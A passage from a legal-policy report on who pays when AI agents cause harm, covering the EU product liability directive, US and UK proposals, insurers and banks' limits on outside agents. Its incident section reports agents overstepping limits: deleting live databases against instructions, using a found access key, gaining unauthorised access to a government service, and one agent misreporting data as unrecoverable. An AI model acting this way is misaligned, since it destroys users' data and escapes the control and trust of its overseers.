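A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, sells one under its own name, or develops one for its own use. The preamble expressly treats AI providers as manufacturers and hosted software as a product. The heating agent's provider is therefore a manufacturer, and the model developer is a component manufacturer. The heating company is not a manufacturer if it only uses an agent it bought, but it would be if it had built the agent for its own use.

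The preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from product liability. A provider might argue that the heating agent only supplied information when it marked the fault report "routine". But the agent also put the report in the queue, which delayed the engineer. The argument would be stronger for an agent that only advised staff.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. This may be of little use with a hosted agent, because a British or American provider can sell to an Irish customer without an importer.

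The directive covers only damage suffered by individuals. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work. If an agent wiped a self-employed person's laptop, the directive would cover the cost of restoring family photographs but not business accounts. If a fire destroyed the laptop, its owner could claim for it because it was partly for private use.

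Pure economic loss does not trigger liability, even when an individual suffers it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who gave their login details to an AI agent would bear any resulting losses. The directive would not help those customers recover their money. Nor does it cover the heating company's £400,000 loss, both because the claimant is a company and because it lost only money.

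### Safety in foreseeable use

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Being unfit for use is not enough by itself. An agent that leaves a carbon monoxide report in the queue may well be defective, while one that sends too many routine reports to engineers may be a poor purchase but is not defective for that reason alone.

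Courts must judge safety partly by the product's reasonably foreseeable use. According to the preamble, this includes the use the manufacturer specifies, the ordinary use that follows from the product's design, and any use that could result from lawful and readily predictable human behaviour. It can also include misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration.

A provider can be liable for uses outside the conditions it validated. If the agent accepts any text, the provider can expect a customer's staff to paste in call transcripts. If many customers service oil boilers, reports about those are foreseeable too. The provider would have a much better defence if the customer had used the agent to sort medical emergencies.

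Warnings protect the provider less than they would in a contract dispute. A notice that the provider tested the agent only on typed reports about gas boilers would be part of the product's presentation, which a court must consider. But according to the preamble, warnings are not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. Blocking other kinds of reports would protect both the householder and the provider better than a warning.

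Even if the use was foreseeable, the householder would still have to prove that the agent was defective by showing that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The directive sets no acceptable error rate. The householder could compare the 4% miss rate with the 0.2% in the provider's test. The provider could answer that trained staff would have missed 3%, and that the existence of a better product does not by itself make the agent defective.

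The agent's purpose could also affect the result. If a product exists to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm does, its failure to do so counts towards finding it defective. The householder would argue that the agent was meant to prevent damage by finding emergencies, while the provider would argue that it was meant to save staff time.

### Learning, updates and control

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software under their control, including a bad update or the lack of an update "necessary to maintain safety". A manufacturer has control if it can still supply updates, which the provider of a hosted agent can do while it runs the service.

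If an update in June made the heating agent worse at finding emergencies, the provider could not escape liability by proving that the original version was safe. Liability is less certain if the provider left the agent unchanged and a new boiler introduced unfamiliar fault codes. The householder could argue that the agent needed an update to remain safe. The provider could argue that the rule covers only cybersecurity updates, because the directive's preamble discusses missing updates mainly in that context, but the article itself has no such limit. The directive does not oblige manufacturers to issue updates, but a manufacturer that issues none may have to pay for the resulting harm.

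The same reasoning applies to agents that keep learning. Suppose the heating agent learned from how staff closed earlier reports and began to ignore mentions of headaches, a symptom of carbon monoxide poisoning. The provider could not avoid liability by showing that it never programmed this behaviour. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

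The provider could still raise the development risk defence, arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, whether or not the provider had it. A trial on a few hundred call transcripts would probably have revealed the heating agent's weakness, so the defence looks poor here. Reed Smith report that Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, while Germany keeps it for most products.

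### When the deployer becomes the manufacturer

A business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. If product safety law defines a substantial modification, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, that definition applies. Otherwise, the change must meet two conditions:

- it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee;
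- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

These two conditions would normally decide whether a change to the heating agent, which is probably not high-risk, is a substantial modification. As under the AI Act, connecting a transcription tool that made the agent less accurate could be a substantial modification, while pasting transcripts into the existing text box probably would not be. Article 25 of the AI Act gives a modifier regulatory duties, whereas this directive requires it to compensate the householder even if it was careful.

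The result also depends on whether the provider consented to the new tool. If it did, the modification is within its control and it remains liable. Under the preamble, a provider does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or not prohibiting the connection. Presenting another company's transcription tool as part of its agent, however, would count as consent.

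The heating company could also argue that nobody can modify a hosted agent outside its provider's control, because the directive's definition of control, read literally, includes a manufacturer that can still supply updates. The provider would reply that the definition deals separately with modifications by third parties and requires the manufacturer's consent to them. No court has yet had to choose between these readings, but the provider's seems more likely to succeed, because the literal one would leave the rule on modifiers with little effect on hosted software.

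A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that its change did not affect. If the agent would have missed the same emergency in a typed report, the heating company could use this defence.

### Disclosure and presumptions

The householder must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The companies will hold most of the evidence. If the householder presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. For the heating agent, this could include test results, records of model changes and complaints from other customers. The court can protect trade secrets, and the defendant can also seek evidence from the householder.

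According to the preamble, the defendant may also have to create documents by compiling or classifying existing evidence. This could help a claimant faced with millions of lines of logs. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark's draft law expressly allows orders to create such documents. Finland's draft limits orders to how a party presents existing evidence.

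The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so the householder might find it harder to obtain the heating company's call recordings if they sued only the provider. Suing both companies could avoid this, but the claim against the heating company would need a separate legal basis.

The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
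- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm.

The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. A single missed report is much less obvious, because even a good agent makes some mistakes. The second presumption may become important for high-risk systems once the AI Act's duties for those systems apply.

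The householder's best chance is a further presumption for complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the householder only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The court must then presume the defect or the link, though the defendant can rebut this. The preamble lists machine learning as a source of such difficulty and does not require a claimant to explain how an AI system works. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which might conflict with the directive's aim of uniform rules.

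Failure rates could help to show that a defect was a likely cause. On the earlier estimates, there is a 95% chance that the agent missed the householder's report because of the new conditions. That falls to 25% if any comparable system would have missed 3% of the new reports, and it would then be hard to call the agent defective. The householder must also link the missed report to the injury. Neither figure would help if an engineer sent immediately would still have arrived too late.

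### Who pays the £300,000

The householder can sue the provider for the full £300,000. The heating company's use of untested reports does not reduce that amount, because a third party's contribution to the harm is no defence against the victim. In Florida, by contrast, Tesla owed only 33% of the compensation because the jury divided the blame. If a defect in the agent's model made the agent defective, the householder could also claim the full amount from the model developer, but could not collect it twice.

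The householder can claim against the heating company under the directive only if the company became a manufacturer. Otherwise, the claim needs another basis that the directive leaves intact, such as negligence or the servicing contract.

The householder's own fault can reduce the damages. If the householder ignored a carbon monoxide alarm and a court found them 20% to blame for that reason, the award would fall to £240,000. Under the directive, no contract term can limit a manufacturer's liability to the victim, so the provider's £60,000 cap does not affect the householder's claim. The householder normally has three years to sue from when they knew, or should reasonably have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable.

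The cap can still affect which company pays in the end. The directive allows one liable manufacturer to recover from another under national law, but it has no rule for claims between a manufacturer and a business that only used the product. National law and the contract decide those claims. The following table assumes that the agent was defective, the householder was not at fault, the contract terms are enforceable, and the contract does not cap what the heating company owes. Where the two companies share the blame, the heating company bears 67% and the provider 33%, the same split as between McGee and Tesla, and the table assumes that national law allows recovery in those shares.

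| What happened | Provider finally pays | Heating company finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| The company used call transcripts; the householder sued the provider | £99,000 | £201,000 |
| The same, but the householder sued the company, whose claim against the provider is capped at £60,000 | £60,000 | £240,000 |
| The householder sued the provider, which has an indemnity for use outside its instructions | £0 | £300,000 |
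| The provider's update alone caused the miss | £300,000 | £0 |
| The company added a tool without consent and this alone created the defect | £0 | £300,000 |

The first two rows differ only in whom the householder sued. If the company's claim for the £400,000 had already used up the cap, the company would bear the entire £300,000 in the second row.

The heating company might try to avoid the cap by compensating the householder and taking over their claim. The directive lets someone who has acquired an injured person's rights bring a claim, which mainly helps insurers that have paid a victim. The company could argue that contract terms cannot limit the householder's claim. The provider would reply that the company agreed to the cap and could not escape it by acquiring another person's claim. The directive does not resolve this dispute.

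The provider may recover from the model developer, unless the defect came from the agent's design or the provider's instructions to the developer. It also cannot recover from a small supplier of a software component if it waived that right in their contract. Freeman and colleagues report that the German and Slovak drafts omitted the waiver rule, and that the German government considered it unnecessary because contract law already allowed such waivers. On that view, a large model developer might also obtain a waiver from a provider with little bargaining power. The householder would still be paid, but the provider would bear the cost of the developer's defect.

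### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on a defendant's fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's output or its failure to produce one. For a high-risk system, a deployer's relevant faults would have included ignoring the instructions and supplying input data irrelevant to the intended purpose. The proposal would therefore have helped people harmed by use outside the tested conditions to sue the deployer. The product liability directive mostly leaves such claims to national law.

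The Commission withdrew the proposed AI liability rules in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring back such rules. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. She wanted a liability law that also covered testing and development.

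Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament, opposed more regulation, arguing that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had likewise said that month that the Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. In the same interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, said several members of Parliament were concerned that neither individuals nor businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm.

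Kokalari's argument is more about preventing harm than compensating victims. Van Sparrentak's comparison leaves out how much the new product liability rules already cover. If a defective AI product injures someone or destroys private property, its manufacturer will be liable, much as the maker of a phone charger is. The larger gaps are in coverage of businesses' losses, claims against careless deployers, and agents that cause harm before anyone has put them on the market.

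Reviving the 2022 text would fill only some of these gaps. It would make fault easier to prove in claims that national law already allows, including claims by companies, but it would not create a new right to compensation for lost money. The heating company would still need a national rule that covered its £400,000 loss.

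## Legislation and regulators in the United States and the United Kingdom

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a general statute that sets out who pays when a business uses an AI agent outside its intended purpose. California has removed one defence, and members of Congress have proposed several liability rules, but none has become law. British regulators have explained what businesses that use agents owe the public, but not what providers owe those businesses. The closest British model is the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which ties responsibility for a self-driving car to the conditions in which the government has authorised it to drive itself.

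### California and Colorado

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it autonomously caused the alleged harm. Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would therefore fail in California.

AB 316 creates no new right to sue, and it preserves other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other parties. If the injured householder lived in California and sued both companies, they could not blame the agent but could still blame each other. The provider could argue that it had not foreseen reports about oil boilers, and the heating company could argue that the provider should have blocked them. AB 316 does not affect the £60,000 cap in their contract.

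Colorado passed an AI statute in 2024, but it never took effect in its original form. It covered AI systems that make or strongly influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination arising from a system's "intended and contracted uses", so their duty did not clearly extend to uses a deployer added. It treated a business that intentionally and substantially modified a system as a developer. It exempted small deployers from some duties, only while they kept to the uses the developer had disclosed.

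Colorado's legislature postponed the statute to 30 June 2026 and then replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither version's duties therefore apply in December 2026. Sorting boiler faults by urgency is also unlikely to be a decision that either version covers.

### Bills before Congress

The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, deals most directly with deployers that depart from a system's intended use. According to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, the bill would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims over them. A deployer would be liable in the same way as a developer if it substantially modified a system, or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended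 use, and this caused the harm.

Liability in the heating example could depend on the word "intentionally." If the instructions limited the agent to typed reports about gas boilers, and a manager read the instructions but approved call transcripts anyway, the company probably misused the agent intentionally. If the instructions didn't mention a limit, or staff pasted in transcripts without knowing of one, the misuse was not intentional, even though the company chose to use the agent. A provider that wanted this protection would have to make its limits hard to overlook.

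The bill could also help the company recover its own money. The section headings listed on Congress.wiki refer to harm to a "business or consumer", so the bill covers businesses as well as individuals. Another section, on "unconscionable liability limitations", would restrict developers' power to limit their liability to deployers by contract. The company might use that section to challenge the £60,000 cap, though it would still have to show that the agent was defective and that its own misuse was not to blame.

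Later proposals mostly concern agents that cause harm nobody wanted, such as by breaking into another company's computers. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act around 1 October 2026. According to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), the bill would make both the operators and the developers of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. It would not apply to the heating agent, which has not hacked anyone.

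Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is broader. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, says that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. The householder would then no longer have to prove that anyone was careless, but the heating company may not count as a third party because it is a customer with a contract.

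The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) sets up a framework for delegating powers to AI agents (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, 2026). It covers agents that individuals authorise to act for them on large online platforms. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an agent certified by a recognised body would be presumed to have complied with the law, though an opponent could rebut that presumption. The firm says the bill leaves some questions open, including who is liable when an agent exceeds its authority or follows an ambiguous instruction.

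Two further draft bills would restrict state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a House draft that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The Senate draft seems more likely than the House draft to override AB 316, because AB 316 governs defences in lawsuits rather than model development.

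| Proposal | Stage reached | Main effect on liability |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Introduced September 2025 | Deployer liable like a developer for intentional misuse or substantial modification |
| House framework | Draft, June 2026 | No state laws on model development for three years |
| AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) | Introduced by July 2026 | Leaves open who is liable when an agent exceeds its authority |
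| Senate framework | Draft, September 2026 | Duty of care for AI companies; overrides state AI laws |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Introduced around 1 October 2026 | Operators and developers liable for hacking |
| CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | Developer liable to third parties even if careful |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

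### Liability instead of new rules

The Trump administration would rather rely on existing liability law than adopt new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate". Eastland reports that former White House AI adviser David Sacks agrees, and that President Trump has suggested the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. The warning came just after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing.

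Several legal experts doubt that existing law is adequate. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm pointed out that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires a person to access a computer intentionally. A company whose agent breaks into a system without being told to may have had no such intention. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, as warning that an agent might do something that would be criminal for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the call for new rules by Hawley, a Republican, puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party.

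The intent problem matters less in ordinary business disputes, because negligence and breach of warranty do not require intent. The householder and the heating company could both bring such claims. Their difficulty, as Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland, is that it remains unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they instruct the models to do. In December, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still found essential gaps, especially in the liability of model developers.

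### The Federal Trade Commission and the person giving the instruction

At a Reuters event on 25 September, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected to language that treats AI agents as independent actors, because companies could use it to avoid liability for results they had caused. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, quotes Ferguson's argument that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" According to Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, Ferguson added that when companies had described systems acting beyond human control, the audit trails later showed that the systems were carrying out instructions.

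These were remarks at a conference, not a rule. Ferguson did not want new legislation until existing consumer protection and product liability law had proved insufficient. But the FTC was already acting under existing law, and had reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Zweifel-Keegan expects that businesses will need to log who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied.

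In the heating example, Bessent would hold the provider liable because it created the agent. Ferguson's comparison suggests that whoever gave the instruction is to blame, which here is the heating company, because it told the agent to sort telephone calls. Hennis notes that Reuters took Ferguson to mean developers, but argues that the same reasoning often applies to the deployer's own staff. If a sales team tells an agent to merge duplicate customer records and it merges two that were not duplicates, Hennis would hold the developer responsible for any fault in the merging logic, and the sales team for giving the agent write access without a review step.

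Ferguson's earlier position also suggests caution about blaming providers for what customers do. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that the FTC should not penalise the developer of a general-purpose tool just because people could use it to deceive. The FTC cancelled the order in 2025.

Comparing an agent to a tool is most useful when the agent does what someone asked and the request was the problem, and less useful when the request was reasonable but the agent carried it out badly. The heating company asked for urgent reports to go to an engineer, but 40 of them did not. The company's logs would prove that it chose to include telephone calls, but not whether the provider should have expected that choice or built a better agent.

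### Britain's four regulators

The four British regulators in the DRCF are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission and the communications regulator Ofcom. On 30 October 2026 they published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individuals. A letter to ministers followed on 16 November. The DRCF (2026) describes the letter as an update on the regulators' joint work that also sets out what they expect of firms bringing such agents to market.

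According to the letter, firms have not consistently approached all the relevant regulators early or openly. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes this passage and notes that the regulators' main concern is harm to consumers. A week later the FCA published its own page of expectations for financial firms and their technology suppliers, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026).

The CMA's guidance of 9 March 2026 on using AI agents under consumer law is more relevant to the heating agent, because that agent works for a business. TLT reports that businesses already use agents in customer service, pricing and refunds. According to Reed Smith, the CMA expects businesses to have people regularly review what their agents do and to correct problems quickly, especially where an agent deals with many customers or with vulnerable ones.

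Regular reviews would have greatly reduced the heating company's losses. If a trained person had checked a random fifth of the roughly 83 untested reports it handles each month, or 17 reports, the chance of finding at least one missed emergency would have been 1 − 0.96¹⁷, or about 50%, in the first month and about 88% within three months. Stopping the untested use after three months would have prevented about 30 of the 40 misses and saved £300,000. The provider could use these figures to argue that the company should bear most of its own loss.

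Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) points out that the CMA can also fine a business that breaks consumer law up to 10% of its annual global turnover. The business would still have its duties to customers even if someone else had made the agent. Whether it could recover anything from the provider would depend on their contract, and English law may not let it pass on a fine at all.

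Lewis Silkin concludes that, because there is no legislation on agents, businesses have to manage the risks largely through the contracts under which they buy and use them. Most of those contracts still include a promise that the system will behave as specified, but the firm thinks this is becoming harder to guarantee. It wants contracts to distinguish between what an AI system was told to do and what it "chose" to do. Neither this distinction nor HHQ's proposed indemnity for acts outside an agent's instructions would help the heating company.

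The firm also says that many large corporate buyers now forbid suppliers, in their contracts, to use any agentic AI, even for internal tasks such as scheduling. If a housing association's maintenance contract contained such a ban, the heating company would breach the contract by using the agent at all, even on typed reports about gas boilers.

### The Law Commission's review

The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, is reviewing product liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, including how it should apply to software and AI. If Parliament extended the Act to standalone software such as the heating agent, the householder could claim against the provider without proving carelessness, as an Irish householder can under the new EU directive.

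The heating company would gain much less from reform, because the 1987 Act covers only death, injury and damage to private property. The company's £400,000 loss would still be excluded unless Parliament also changed the kinds of loss the Act covers. Reform could even increase the company's exposure if, as in the EU, a business that substantially modified an agent became liable as its manufacturer.

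### Authorised conditions for self-driving cars

No British statute covers office software the way the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers driving. The Act lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if one of its features can drive it safely and legally without a person monitoring or controlling it. The government judges this only for the places and circumstances in which the feature is meant to work, so a motorway feature can qualify even if it could not cope with a city street. Systems that need constant supervision, like the one in *Benavides v. Tesla*, do not qualify, so their drivers remain responsible for the driving.

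Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible to regulators for how the vehicle drives itself. While the vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", has immunity from prosecution for offences arising from the way it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The immunity does not cover duties the person can still perform, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts.

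If the car is about to leave its authorised conditions, it issues a transition demand, which signals the user-in-charge to take over. The user-in-charge keeps the immunity until they take control or a set period ends, and then has a driver's ordinary responsibilities. If they do not respond, the car must still deal with the situation safely, for example by stopping. For vehicles with no user-in-charge, such as driverless taxis, a licensed operator must oversee each journey.

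A separate statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then claim against whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. If the accident was wholly due to the negligence of the person in charge in letting the car drive itself when this was not appropriate, the insurer owes that person nothing but must still compensate other victims.

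The 2024 Act also bars companies from advertising an unauthorised vehicle in a way that could confuse people into thinking it can drive itself. Companies commit an offence if they give regulators false safety information or withhold what they must disclose. The government planned to have the full system operating in the second half of 2027, so there is little experience of how it works.

### What an equivalent for software agents would need

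An equivalent statute for AI agents would need someone to set the authorised conditions. The government can do this for cars because they all perform the same task, and road traffic law already sets a standard for doing it properly. Agents do thousands of tasks, most of which have no such standard. Government approval might be practical for a few dangerous uses, such as sorting gas emergency calls. For the rest, the provider would have to declare the conditions, and the law would need to stop it from declaring them so narrowly that it was never responsible.

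The agent would also have to recognise when it was leaving those conditions and hand over to a person who had time to act. Software could easily detect a call transcript, stop, and queue the report for staff, but a handover at two in the morning is of little use if nobody reads the queue until nine. The statute would need to set how quickly the deployer must respond and what the agent should do in the meantime, such as treating as urgent every report it cannot classify.

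The effect on the heating company depends on which inputs the agent could recognise. Suppose again that 15 of the 40 misses were in calls about gas boilers and 25 in written reports about oil boilers. If the agent handed every call to staff, the company would be responsible for sorting the calls from then on. If the agent accepted the oil reports without a warning, the provider would remain responsible for them, and the 25 misses would cost it £250,000, compared with at most £60,000 under the existing contract. A provider facing that risk would either test its agent on oil boilers or make it ask which fuel a boiler uses before sorting the report.

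This result assumes that the statute covers lost money, which the rules for cars mostly do not. The 2018 Act makes insurers pay for injuries and damaged property, so a close copy for AI agents would protect the householder but leave the company to seek its £400,000 under its contract. Such a law would also need an insurer to pay first. British law has required motorists to carry insurance for almost a century, but it has no such requirement for businesses that supply or use AI agents.

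## Where losses fall in practice and what insurers cover

In the clearest public cases of an AI agent causing damage, the business using the agent bore most of the loss, sometimes with a refund from the provider. Since October 2026, several large American banks have told customers to expect the same if an outside agent misuses their accounts. Insurance can cover part of such a loss, but some liability policies now exclude AI, and policies on an agent's performance generally pay only for uses the insurer has assessed.

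### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin restored it with Replit's rollback feature. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and offered a refund.

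PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its live database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude, for a routine job in a test environment. When the agent's login details did not work, it found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The recent backups were on the same volume, so PocketOS had to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails until Railway recovered the data.

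Responsibility is harder to divide in the second case. Cursor supplied the agent, and Anthropic supplied the model. Railway's system carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, and PocketOS had left a powerful key where the agent could find it. Crane publicly blamed Cursor and Railway.

Both customers used a coding agent for coding, which is what the providers sold it for. The heating company would have a weaker claim than either because it gave its agent kinds of reports the agent had not been tested on.

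Incidents in which a provider runs its own agent reveal little about how two companies would divide a loss. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt part of Amazon's own cloud system, and a cost-tracking service was down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad permissions, not the AI. That distinction would matter a great deal if the provider and the customer were separate companies, but Amazon was both. OpenAI was also running its own agent when the agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026.

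### The banks' restrictions

*‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Medicare incident was one of several that preceded JPMorgan Chase's decision to block outside agents from its customers' accounts. In September, Meta had launched Muse, a personal agent that users could connect to their bank and investment accounts. On 13 October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that letting in any outside agent was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". He also warned that customers who authorise such an agent are responsible for that decision, according to 凤凰网's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026).

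Other institutions have set similar limits. Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers can share read-only data through certain approved services. Bank of America is limiting access until it works out who is liable for payments an agent authorises, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes both banks' policies. The broker Charles Schwab plans to let agents read balances and research through a controlled channel, but not transfer money.

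Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that JPMorgan changed its terms on 27 October so that a customer who gives an outside AI access accepts all the losses, even when the agent does something unintended. Citi's November terms make customers bear the loss even if the agent is hacked or leaks their login details.

Wells Fargo's terms, which took effect on 24 November, treat an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). They also apply to business banking. A customer who withdraws an agent's permission must keep proof and show it on request, and remains responsible until the bank has been told. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if the customer can prove that the agent received an order to stop but carried on.

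There is little public evidence of losses behind these changes. Axios reported in October that banks had detected outside agents in customers' accounts and that some of the agents seemed to have exceeded their instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

### US rules on unauthorised transfers

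Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, limits what a customer can lose to an unauthorised transfer. After a bank card is stolen, the limit is usually $50 if the customer reports the theft within two business days and $500 if they report it later. If the customer has not reported an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sent the statement showing it, they can lose everything taken after those 60 days. A bank cannot raise these limits by contract or because the customer was careless.

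The limits do not protect a customer who gave someone access to the account. The rule's official commentary gives the example of a relative or colleague who exceeds the authority they were given. The customer is fully liable for that person's transfers until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. This is why withdrawing permission matters under Wells Fargo's terms.

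Suppose a customer gives an agent a password to pay a $200 bill, and it sends $2,000. If the law treats the agent like a relative who was given the password, the customer bears the extra $1,800. If the law treats the extra $1,800 as an unauthorised transfer, a customer who reports it promptly loses at most $50.

The exception covers access given to a "person", which can mean a company but is unlikely to mean software. A bank would probably argue that the customer had given access to the agent's provider. The customer could reply that nobody at the provider had decided to send the money. Colliander notes that no court or regulator has settled the point.

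If a thief hacks the agent and transfers money, the transfer looks unauthorised under Regulation E because the customer never gave the thief access. Citi's terms therefore probably cannot make a consumer bear that loss.

Businesses have much less protection than consumers, because Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal purposes. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank that followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can generally treat a payment from a business account as authorised. A business whose agent logs in with valid details and pays the wrong supplier would probably have no claim against its bank.

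When an agent buys the wrong thing, its user may also want to cancel the purchase. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted, suggests that an agent can bind its user to a contract without human review. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* adds that individuals may be able to cancel if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, and that a provider cannot remove this right by contract. But the Act covers errors an individual makes when dealing with somebody else's automated system, so it fits less well when the individual's own agent made the mistake. The right also applies only to individuals, not companies.

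### Whether the banks' position is fair

Banks have a good argument that they may lack the information to judge an agent's payments. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer authorised. A Wells Fargo spokesperson pointed out that customers can also grant and withdraw an agent's permission outside the bank's systems. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026), two industry leaders said that banks had not built their fraud and identity checks for software acting as the customer. If banks had to refund every agent's mistake, they would be insuring products they had not chosen or tested.

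But the banks also have money at stake, because an agent could keep moving idle cash to whichever account pays the most interest. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, which found that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half the three banks' combined earnings. Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charles Scharf, said such fears are overblown because customers can already move their money online. Citi's terms exempt its own AI agents, which suggests that the bank mainly objects to agents it does not control.

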